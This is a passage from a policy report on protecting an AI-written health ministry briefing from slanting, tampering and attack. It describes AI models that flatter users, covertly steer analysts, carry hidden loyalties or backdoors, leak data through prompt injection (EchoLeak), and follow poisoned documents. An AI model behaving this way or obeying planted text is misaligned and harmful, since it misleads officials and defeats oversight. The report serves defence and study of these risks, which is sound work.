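| Dissents filed | A sharp fall | People agree more | Look at their separate private judgments |
| Questions withdrawn | Leaders drop them after a worrying first answer | Events made them irrelevant | Ask for a written reason each time |
| Transfers and promotions | Dissenters move or stall more often | They performed poorly | Compare earlier performance ratings |

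Rewrites are the easiest sign of pressure to test. Suppose the synthesizer's operators save every draft, and 40 rewrites in three months change how serious a problem sounds. Thirty of them make it sound less serious. If either direction were equally likely, 30 or more of the 40 would make the problem sound less serious only about one time in 900, so chance is a poor explanation.

The synthesizer may still be exaggerating and the editors correcting it. To test this, the auditor can compare rewrites on subjects where the minister has made public promises with rewrites on subjects where the minister has not. If 30 of 40 rewrites are reassuring in the first group and 20 of 40 in the second, chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred. Rovner's account would also predict this pattern.

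Later events provide a stronger test. The editors deserve thanks if the reassuring versions turn out to be more accurate, but if the first drafts do, the ministry has a problem even if no one intended it. To keep the scoring fair, reviewers should see the two versions in random order without knowing which came first. At three minutes per rewrite, three reviewers would need about 12 hours in total to score all 80.

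A fall in dissents is harder to interpret. If analysts filed 12 last year and 3 this year, they may agree more with the brief, or they may have learned to keep quiet. The judgments each analyst wrote down before seeing the brief can help distinguish the two. If those judgments differ from the brief as often as they did last year, analysts still disagree but have stopped saying so.

Those private records need protection too. If the minister's office can see who wrote each one, analysts will start to censor them as well. The auditor could hold the names and give managers only the totals, though in a team of five it may be easy to guess who disagreed.

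Managers who know about the counts can also avoid them by asking for changes by telephone or giving the assignment to someone more agreeable. The ministry can require editors to record spoken requests, but some will probably go unrecorded. Auditors should therefore interview a few people who have recently left, since they have less to lose by describing unrecorded requests.

### What ombudsmen, standards, dissent and tenure achieve

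An ombudsman gives analysts someone to talk to outside their own chain of command. The 2004 intelligence reform law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to have one. Zulauf writes in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the ombudsman can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and start inquiries.

Ombudsmen seem to be better at documenting political pressure than at stopping it. Zulauf described the slanting of the 2020 election analysis in detail, but he did not report to the Senate until two months after the vote. Curlee points out that the ombudsman works in the director's office and reports to people who may be applying the pressure. She wants the ombudsman to have a direct line to the congressional committees and wants advance written notice of any ombudsman's removal.

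An ombudsman at the ministry should be able to send a complaint straight to an outside audit committee. A deadline matters as much as independence. If the brief goes out every morning, a finding that arrives in two months will be too late for most of the decisions it could have informed. The ombudsman could be allowed to attach a short note to a disputed item within a day, without changing the item itself.

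Objectivity standards, such as those in Directive 203, give an analyst a respectable reason to refuse a bad edit. But someone has to enforce them, and leaders can use them against analysts, as critics say Ratcliffe did. Curlee proposes that whenever a report is recalled or substantially revised, the reasons be put in writing, the congressional committees be notified, and any dissents be preserved. A director could then correct a bad report, and others could check the correction. The ministry can adopt the same rule at almost no cost by keeping withdrawn briefs on file.

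Recorded dissent has worked better, as the 1969 footnote suggests. It depends on the dissenter having a different boss. Helms could remove a paragraph from his own agency's draft, but he could not stop the State Department from restoring it. At the ministry, the drug-resistance team should report to someone other than the official who approves the morning brief, and it should write its own dissent rather than leave that to the editor.

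Protected tenure addresses the fear of dismissal most directly, but it depends on someone enforcing it. American inspectors general have the protection that Curlee wants for the ombudsman. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

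Notice can still embarrass a leader, but it won't stop one who doesn't care about the reaction. A stronger rule would require an outside body to approve the removal of the head of assessment. Under that rule, a poor head of assessment might keep the job for months while the outside body considers the case. The ministry could reduce this problem by appointing people for fixed terms of four or five years and letting the outside body suspend someone on full pay in urgent cases.

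## Controlling who can change what the AI says

Protecting the head of assessment from dismissal does little good if an engineer can alter the morning brief overnight without approval. In a human office, the people who wrote the drafts would probably notice if someone slanted the summary. An AI synthesizer depends on settings, files and training that few of its readers see, and one change to them can affect every item in every brief.

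### Six places to tilt a brief

The health ministry can start by listing everyone who can change the synthesizer's output, including people at the company that supplies the model.

| Point of control | Who usually holds it | How it could tilt the brief | Trace a change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store and access rules | Records staff and system administrators | Stop loading one district's reports | Access and deletion logs |
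| Retrieval ranking | Engineers | Score some sources lower | An altered setting or line of code |
| System prompt | The team that runs the synthesizer | Tell the model to leave out unconfirmed reports | An altered sentence, if the software keeps old versions |
| Further training | A contractor or the supplier | Reward reassuring summaries | Training records, and a model whose new numbers nobody can read |
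| Supplier's behaviour rules | The supplier | Steer the model away from a subject | A revised public document, or nothing |
| Model updates | The supplier | Replace the model but keep its name | A version number, or only different answers |

A ranking change is easy to miss. Suppose an engineer multiplies the similarity score of every passage from a border clinic by 0.97, because those clinics send many duplicates. If the cut-off one morning falls at 0.80, a clinic passage that would have scored 0.82 now scores 0.795 and is left out. Anyone who searches for the clinic's report by name will still find it, but the model that writes the brief never receives the passage.

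The ministry can inspect its own store, ranking and prompt, but it has to trust the supplier for much of the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind disclosed the system prompts of its leading systems. A customer that builds its own synthesizer normally writes its own prompt, but the supplier's training still affects how the model follows it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier's behaviour affects everyone who depends on it, directly or through other companies. The ministry and its district offices could therefore get the same bias from two products that look unrelated but depend on the same supplier.

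A human office can slant a summary too, but usually more people have to cooperate. Suppose playing down drug resistance for a year would require eight people to know about it, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that nobody tells is 43 percent (0.9⁸). If one engineer can do it alone, the chance that it stays secret is 90 percent. A single human editor can also do a lot of damage. One official removed "we judge" from the public paper on Iraq, but his colleagues had the earlier text and could compare the two.

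### The changes to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. Its history in 2025 shows how much one person can do with a system prompt.

In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval.

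It happened again three months later. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and immediately brought up South Africa.

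xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but according to Neowin (2025), the company said that the person had circumvented it. The company did not say who it was. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI told it to be willing to give "politically incorrect" answers. This time xAI had chosen the instruction itself. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company soon removed it. xAI's later explanation quoted another line from the prompt, about not being afraid to offend people. The programmer Simon Willison could not find that line in the prompt history that xAI had published. He said the company's manual process clearly wasn't adequate and recommended that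 software publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

The New York Times found a subtler shift when it put the same 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarizes the results. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion, so the prompts only partly controlled its answers. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

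Users noticed the May change within hours because the answers were absurd. They would have had much more trouble noticing a small shift across 41 questions, since each answer looked reasonable on its own.

### Changes that passed the company's own tests

Requiring approval would not have prevented OpenAI's best-known mistake of this kind. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

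OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that proved sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update based on the favorable results despite the testers' concerns.

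OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it had expected the effect to be subtle.

The ministry could repeat this mistake on a small scale by asking readers to rate each item in the brief and training the synthesizer on the ratings. If the minister gives bad news a thumbs-down, the synthesizer will learn to write less of it, even though nobody decided that it should.

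Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a single line in a system prompt that limited the company's coding assistant to 25 words between steps and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no decline, and released it on 16 April 2026. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

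Two other changes had already made the assistant seem worse that spring. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other contained a bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning. The three changes affected different users at different times, so Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation. It now tests every prompt change more broadly and removes lines one at a time to see what each does.

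Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether anyone made a change. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. When asked that day about fraud in the 2020 election, it said official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome, contradicting President Trump. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that a day later it answered the same question by saying it did not comment on past elections. It still contradicted Trump about inflation. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. Someone may have edited the prompt for political reasons, or applied a general rule against political commentary. A public change log would have shown which.

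### Hidden loyalties

In all these cases, someone with the right access could have read the instruction or traced the fault. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar also consider changes that would be much harder to find.

Davidson and his coauthors start from the fact that people who seize power need help. A general planning a coup depends on soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or expose the plot. If AI systems could do that work, a few people might no longer need anyone else's consent. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that openly obey him. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself. Someone at an AI company could also train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally for its users while secretly serving one person's interests. Davidson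 and his coauthors argue that such a model could pass the loyalty on to successors it helps build.

A synthesizer with a hidden loyalty could be useful to someone who isn't planning a coup. For instance, it might rank complaints about its supplier's products a little lower than other complaints, and there would be no altered setting for the ministry to find.

Experiments support part of this argument. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the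 fourth failed because it could only question the model, as an ordinary customer would.

Those researchers planted fairly simple behaviours. It is still conjecture that someone could give a model a broad loyalty to one person, hide it from colleagues who test the model, and have it survive into later versions. The Grok incidents suggest that crude attempts get noticed, but they provide little evidence about whether careful ones would be.

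*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe risks from AI. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it within five years above 10 percent, even with practical safeguards. These figures measure how worried the experts are, and they cover much more than hidden loyalties.

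The ministry can't rule out a hidden loyalty by questioning the model, as the fourth team's failure shows. It can ask the supplier for evidence that outside auditors have examined the model's training, and its own tests can include questions where the supplier has something to gain from the answer. A second opinion from people who read the raw reports would help more, because they don't share the model's training.

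### How much influence a tilted summary has

Someone who controls a chatbot may have less influence over its users than they hope. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some participants got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the ordinary chatbot, and a random share of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

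Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero on that question alone. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A covert effect did appear on a broader three-question scale, but it was about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants in the covert group never encountered it. But people who heard more of the covert arguments were no more persuaded than people who heard fewer. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained discussion. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

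An AI writing a morning brief doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up health, because the minister reads the brief to learn about it. A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to that situation. Participants were told to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to present it favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved opinion about five times as much as the covert arguments on basic income had, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

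A synthesizer can also influence a reader by leaving out reports, which gives the reader no argument to resist. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the malaria drug is failing, or odds of 1 to 9. Three independent reports each double the odds and two others each halve them, so a complete brief would raise the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. If the synthesizer leaves out two of the worrying reports, the odds fall to 1 to 18, or about 5 percent, even though every sentence in the brief is true and the minister has reasoned correctly from it.

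Velez and colleagues did not test biased sources, which they say could have larger effects. Older experiments on ranking suggest the same. For *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters search results about candidates and varied their order. They report that a biased order could increase the number who favoured a candidate by 20 percent or more, often without people noticing it. That is a proportional increase, so it can't be compared directly with the 21 percentage points. Many of the participants also knew little about the candidates, whereas a minister has advisers and opinions.

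The best recent evidence on experts comes from a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a programme with an AI agent's help and recommend whether to expand it or stop it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the programme offered advice to farms in a fictional cooperative. The analysts faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for it.

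The analysts sided with the agent on 86 percent of those choices, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The agent was also randomly assigned a preference about the final recommendation, but its effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. The four choices of method had more influence on the recommendation. Knowing only which options the agent had favoured, the researchers could predict 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common one. Only 15 percent of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

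Someone who wanted to influence the minister might therefore do better to bias the early steps, such as which clinics to count or which months to compare, than the conclusion. But the trial was small, the task took about an hour, and nobody's reputation depended on the answer. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters more to them or the agent's preference conflicts with their own. This is plausible, though she has not tested it.

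None of these experiments followed senior leaders who read a slanted brief every morning. The 1-point result is probably too low for a synthesizer, because covert arguments on a rare subject are a weak form of influence. The 86 percent result is probably too high for a minister with firm views and other sources, but it may be close for technical choices the minister has never thought about.

### When every reader gets a different brief

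A slant is harder to notice when each reader gets a tailored brief. If someone slants only the minister's version, the hospital directors never see it and can't object. Suppose 30 people read the same slanted text, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing the slant. The chance that at least one notices is 79 percent (1 − 0.95³⁰). If only the minister reads the slanted text, the chance is 5 percent.

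Tailoring also means leaders read less of the same text. If the synthesizer picks 10 of the day's 40 claims for each reader, and the selections are unrelated, two readers will share 2.5 claims on average. Real selections would overlap more.

The synthesizer may also adapt to what a reader likes. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that memory did so in general. A synthesizer that records which items the minister opens could gradually stop offering the kinds the minister skips.

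The practitioners in The Cipher Brief who favour tailoring also want readers' questions to help set analysts' priorities, which would keep the work relevant. But if the minister asks about hospital beds every day, the office may spend less time on malaria, which would make everyone's brief worse.

A compromise is to give every reader the same core text, word for word, and put tailored material in a labelled annex. At 30 words each, 40 core claims take about five minutes to read. The annex can explain what a claim means for one hospital or district, but it can't contradict the core or replace it. The software should also save each reader's questions with the answers and let the other readers see them. Some officials will ask fewer questions if others can see them, so the ministry could delay sharing them briefly.

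### Change control for the ministry

Two people should approve each change to the access rules, ranking, system prompt or training. One can be the engineer who proposes the change, but the other should work for the auditor, not for the minister's office or the team that runs the synthesizer. The 1,200 reports that arrive each day don't need this approval.

A written rule isn't enough, since someone got around xAI's review process. The ministry's server can compute a fingerprint of the current settings, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It can then refuse to run any version that the two people haven't approved. An administrator might be able to switch that check off, so the auditor should keep a separate list of approved codes and compare it with the server's each morning.

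The two-person rule could cause harm in an emergency if the second person is asleep. One authorized person should therefore be able to restore the last approved version alone, but installing a new version should still require two people. OpenAI needed about a day to return to its old model. The ministry can be faster if it keeps the previous settings ready and practises the switch.

The software should log each change as soon as it takes effect, with the old and new wording, the reason, both names and the test results. Everyone who reads the brief should be able to see the log. Publishing it more widely would let outsiders run tests like the one the New York Times ran on Grok, but it could also help someone plant documents. The ministry may therefore have to delay or withhold some details about ranking.

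The ministry then needs a fixed set of test cases to rerun after every change. It could start with the 200 past cases it collected to compare its assessors. For each case, auditors write down one key fact that a faithful brief must include. The people who write the prompt should not see the cases, or they may adjust the prompt until it works for these cases and few others.

Some cases should come in pairs with the same numbers but different descriptions, such as a failing drug the minister has praised and one the minister has never mentioned. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that some AI agents analyse the same numbers differently when the description changes.

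Graders need to compare conclusions as well as figures. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested a prompt that told agents to look for results supporting a hypothesis. One agent's estimates barely changed, but its written conclusions nearly always supported the hypothesis. The same prompt backfired with another agent, whose share of significant positive results fell from 15.8 to 5 percent. When the ministry changes models, it can't assume that an instruction will have the same effect.

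The graders should not know which version produced an answer. An AI model could do some of the grading, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence.

Each rerun costs about $20 in model fees and takes ten hours to grade, so testing three changes a month separately takes 30 hours. Testing several changes together would save time, but engineers would not know which one caused a problem. Testing them only separately can miss problems that arise in combination. OpenAI's changes looked fine separately but may have caused the problem together. The ministry should test each important change alone and then the final version as a whole.

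The institution should also run the questions in any month when nobody has reported a change, because that may be its only way to detect an unannounced update by the supplier.

### A before-and-after comparison

Suppose the team wants to add a line to the system prompt: "Keep each item under 30 words and lead with confirmed findings." The auditor runs the 200 cases with the old prompt and the new one, and graders record whether each brief includes the key fact.

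| | New prompt includes it | New prompt omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt includes it | 152 | 18 | 170 |
| Old prompt omits it | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

The share of key facts in the brief falls from 85 to 79 percent. The auditor can judge the change only from the 24 cases where the two prompts produce different results. If the new line made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and 18 or more losses out of 24 would occur only about one time in 88.

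The synthesizer's output also varies when nobody changes anything, so the auditor runs the old prompt a second time. The two runs differ in 17 cases, with nine losses and eight gains. Some switching is therefore normal, but normal variation doesn't explain the lopsided result from the new prompt.

Half of the cases have a key fact that the minister would welcome, such as a shipment that arrived early, and the other half have an unwelcome one. The auditor looks at the two halves separately.

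| Key fact | Old prompt includes it | New prompt includes it | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 88 of 100 | 87 of 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Unwelcome | 82 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 15 | 4 |

Because of the new line, the minister no longer sees 1 percent of the welcome facts and 11 percent of the unwelcome ones. A difference that large between the two groups would occur by chance only about one time in 28. The team probably didn't intend it, but a rule that favours short, confirmed items works against early warnings.

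The auditor refuses the change, and the team tries again with "Keep each item under 30 words, not counting any statement of doubt." The output from this version includes 168 key facts. It leaves out nine that the old prompt's output included and adds seven. The two people approve it, and the log records both attempts.

The approved line could still do some harm. With 200 cases and this much switching, the true effect could be anywhere from about 5 points worse to 3 points better. A 200-case test would often miss a 3-point drop. Detecting one reliably would take about 800 cases and 40 hours of grading. The ministry could save the larger set for a new model or a major rewrite of the prompt, and use the 200 cases for smaller changes.

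## Preparing for planted information, theft and outages

Outsiders can damage the morning brief without changing the synthesizer's settings. They can send the synthesizer false reports, or break in and copy the information it holds. An ordinary software fault can also stop it when the minister most needs it. The ministry has only one synthesizer, so any of these problems can affect every reader at once.

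### Reports from agents whom Moscow controlled

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. In 1985 he betrayed ten American agents, at least nine of whom died. He also told Moscow how the CIA checked that its agents were genuine, which helped Moscow feed Washington selected information through agents it controlled.

The CIA's rules allowed officers to pass on reports from such agents if they clearly warned readers. In October 1995 the agency's director, John Deutch, disclosed in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* that officers had left the warning off some of the most sensitive reports from human sources (Deutch, 1995).

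In *Spy’s Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, Risen gives the figures Deutch released that December. The CIA had sent policymakers 35 reports from controlled agents and 60 from agents it had some suspicions about, all without a proper warning. Three of the 95 went to the president. Senator Arlen Specter had earlier said that 11 had reached presidents.

According to a 1997 account by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, found that the agency had done little to check its Soviet and Russian sources, even after Moscow had executed several agents. The CIA had suspected some sources as early as 1986. According to Time's *The CIA*, officials discovered the deception in 1991 and still sent reports without warnings to the White House and the Pentagon. Hitz recommended holding 12 officers responsible, 11 of whom had already retired.

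Some of the officers thought they had already screened out the false material and feared that a warning would make readers ignore valuable reports. That fear had some basis. Much of what these agents supplied was probably true, since a controlled agent who passes on only lies soon loses credibility.

Specter said the reports might have led the Pentagon to waste billions of dollars on weapons. Deutch called the effect negligible in some cases and marginal in others. Preliminary studies by the State and Defense Departments found that the reports had played no significant role in any decision. But the departments were judging their own decisions, and nobody can know what readers would have concluded if they had seen the warnings.

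The health ministry could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose its inspectors suspect a drug company of paying a clerk at one clinic to report good results. They keep quiet to protect their investigation, so the synthesizer goes on citing the clinic. The inspectors need a way to mark a source "do not rely on this" without giving a reason. The software can then flag the source's claims, as it does for withdrawn reports.

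Deutch's own remedy was similar. He set up an independent review of sensitive reports under the National Intelligence Council, which was meant to tell readers more about sources without interfering too much in operations.

### How a document can steer an AI

A false report can mislead an AI synthesizer just as it can a person, but software makes it easy to send many. Suppose the ministry puts the chance that a vaccine shipment is contaminated at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Five apparently independent reports then arrive, each strong enough to double the odds, and together they raise the odds to 32 to 9, a chance of 78 percent. If one person wrote all five, that estimate is far too high.

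Counting all reports from unverified senders as one source limits the damage, because the same five reports then raise the chance only to 18 percent. The rule also gives less weight to reports from five honest strangers who have noticed a real problem, so a sudden cluster of such reports should prompt a phone call.

Retrieval makes planted documents more effective, because a false document only has to rank highly for one question. For *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts for each question they targeted to a store of millions of texts. The AI gave the answer they had chosen about 90 percent of the time, so the size of the store gave no protection. Their questions were short and factual, however, whereas a morning brief draws on many reports.

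A document can also contain instructions. The language model receives the operator's instructions and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot always distinguish a command from text it should summarize. A sentence hidden in one report might therefore change how the model treats the others. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant, and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email with instructions meant for Copilot, and the employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files, follow the instructions and leak some of the files' contents. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

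Filters that look for hidden instructions help less than their test results suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had seemed to stop nearly every attack. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they defeated most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time.

A persistent attacker can get past even a filter that keeps working. If the filter catches 95 percent of planted reports, someone who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of honest reports, it will stop 12 a day. A person can read those 12 in 24 minutes, so the ministry should hold flagged reports for review and never delete them automatically. The nurse's report could easily be one of them, since a filter may flag anything unusual.

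*SoK*, a 2026 review of AI security in essential services by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, describes how such an attack might unfold at an electricity company. Someone tampers with a source that the company's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure, and other software reuses the bad information. The scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated something like each step before the operator's decision.

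### Poisoned training documents

Planted documents can also affect a model during training, before any customer uses it. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training data included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

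About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm. The researchers did not know whether the result would hold for much larger models or for subtler behaviour, such as playing down one company's drug. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data.

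The ministry can't inspect its supplier's training data, but it can control its own. It should not train the synthesizer on raw reports from outside, even though they look like ideal material, because it receives 438,000 reports a year and nobody would notice 250 planted ones. If it needs training examples, staff can write or check a few hundred by hand.

### Limiting what a planted document can do

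The ministry will not catch every planted document, so it should limit the damage one can do. Simon Willison, the programmer who examined xAI's published prompts, warns against any AI system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three. The synthesizer cannot do its job without private data and untrusted text, so the ministry should remove its ability to send information out.

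The synthesizer would write only to the editor's draft queue. It couldn't send email, and the draft couldn't load images or links from outside the ministry. The drawback is that it also couldn't look anything up online or ask a clinic to clarify a report, so staff would have to do both.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues had one model plan each task from the user's request alone, so that text in a retrieved document could not change the plan. Their system completed 77 percent of test tasks with guaranteed protection, while a system without that protection completed 84 percent. This approach prevents leaks, but planted text can still distort the synthesizer's brief.

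The ministry could borrow the idea by having a model read each outside report on its own and fill in a short form with the place, the number of patients, the claim and any doubt. Another step would write the brief from the forms. An instruction hidden in one report could then spoil that report's form but would be much less likely to affect how the other 1,199 are treated. The boxes on the form should be short because instructions could pass through them too, although some details won't fit and will be lost.

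None of this stops a convincing false report. To catch one, the ministry depends on knowing who sent each report and on evidence from other sources, such as its random phone calls to clinics.

### What a thief would learn

In November 2026 news organizations reported that hackers had broken into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse open-source material. According to the Associated Press report *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (Cooper, 2026), the breach involved no classified information, and it was unclear who was responsible or what they had obtained. A source cited in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the agencies had resolved the disruption.

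Backus and Miller (2026), in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, relay a New York Times report that the breach was also believed to have exposed information at other agencies. All of these accounts depend on unnamed sources. They also don't identify the breached system, so it may not have been OSIRIS, the CIA's AI tool for open-source material.

*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress on why public information is worth stealing. He explains that the value lies in what analysts do with it. A thief who can see their searches learns which subjects the agencies care about and which they are neglecting. Bernstein was commenting as an outsider and did not claim that the hackers had obtained any searches.

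The ministry's questions would be just as revealing. Suppose a drug distributor obtained a week of them and saw that officials had asked how much of the standard malaria drug was left, what the alternative cost, and who could deliver 2 million doses within a month. Each answer might be public, but together the questions suggest that the ministry is about to change drugs. If the distributor raised its price by 20 cents a dose, the ministry would pay 400,000 dollars more. A smuggler of fake medicines might be more interested in a district that nobody had asked about for three months, because officials may be paying less attention to it.

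Combining reports in one store also increases how much a thief can take at once. Suppose any store has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year. With one store, the ministry has a 2 percent chance of having every report exposed. With ten separate district stores, it has an 18 percent chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.98¹⁰), but each breach exposes only a tenth of the reports, so the average loss is the same.

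Separate stores are better if a complete collection is worth much more to a thief than its parts, as the malaria questions suggest. A single store lets someone compare reports, which was the reason for building it, and is better if the ministry can afford to protect one store properly but not ten. For most ministries the sensible choice is probably one well-protected store that holds less.

The store can replace names with codes. The synthesizer can still link two reports from the same nurse, but a thief can't identify her without the separate list that matches codes to names. The ministry can also cap how many reports one account may open in a day. At 200 a day, a thief with one stolen login would need six years to copy a year's reports. The synthesizer's account needs a much higher limit, so no person should be able to log in with it.

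Audit records are a harder problem. A log of every question, retrieved passage and rejected draft helps an auditor find political pressure, but it would also show a thief how the ministry thinks. The ministry could move records older than 90 days to offline storage, with the auditor holding the key. An audit of last year's briefs would then take an extra day to start.

### When the network fails

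On 17 November 2026, a week before the CIA breach became public, the internal network that carries the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified communications was working only intermittently. *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters because tens of thousands of employees logging in at once would have overloaded the network. One source said it had been unstable for weeks.

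When the NSA's classified communications network went down, officials expected the agency's backup centres around the country to take over collecting signals intelligence. The agency said its "mission-critical capabilities remain fully operational" (ABC News, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026). By that evening it had closed the headquarters to most employees. On the second day, a source said classified work was continuing without difficulty (Matishak, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026). The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, 2026).

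The backup arrangements seem to have worked, but the evidence comes from the agency and from anonymous sources. Nobody has published how much the backup centres collected or how late the resulting reports were.

Maintenance appears to have caused the outage. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed it to work on PHP, a common programming language. Starks lists the outage among recent intrusions, but Clayton and Senator Mark Warner, a leading Democrat on intelligence, both said the evidence suggested it was not an attack. They also thought that organizations were rushing to repair weak points in their software, and Warner said the pressure came from AI's ability to find so many of them so quickly.

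If the ministry delays a security repair, hackers have longer to break in, but a rushed repair may stop the synthesizer. The ministry can reduce both risks by keeping a standby copy, repairing that first and running it for a few hours before repairing the main system.

The NSA had a worse failure in January 2000, when its headquarters computers went down for three days. Matishak writes that the agency eventually blamed a software anomaly and infrastructure problems, and that recovery took thousands of hours of work and a reported $1.5 million. The agency said at the time that it had kept collecting intelligence but could not process it at headquarters.

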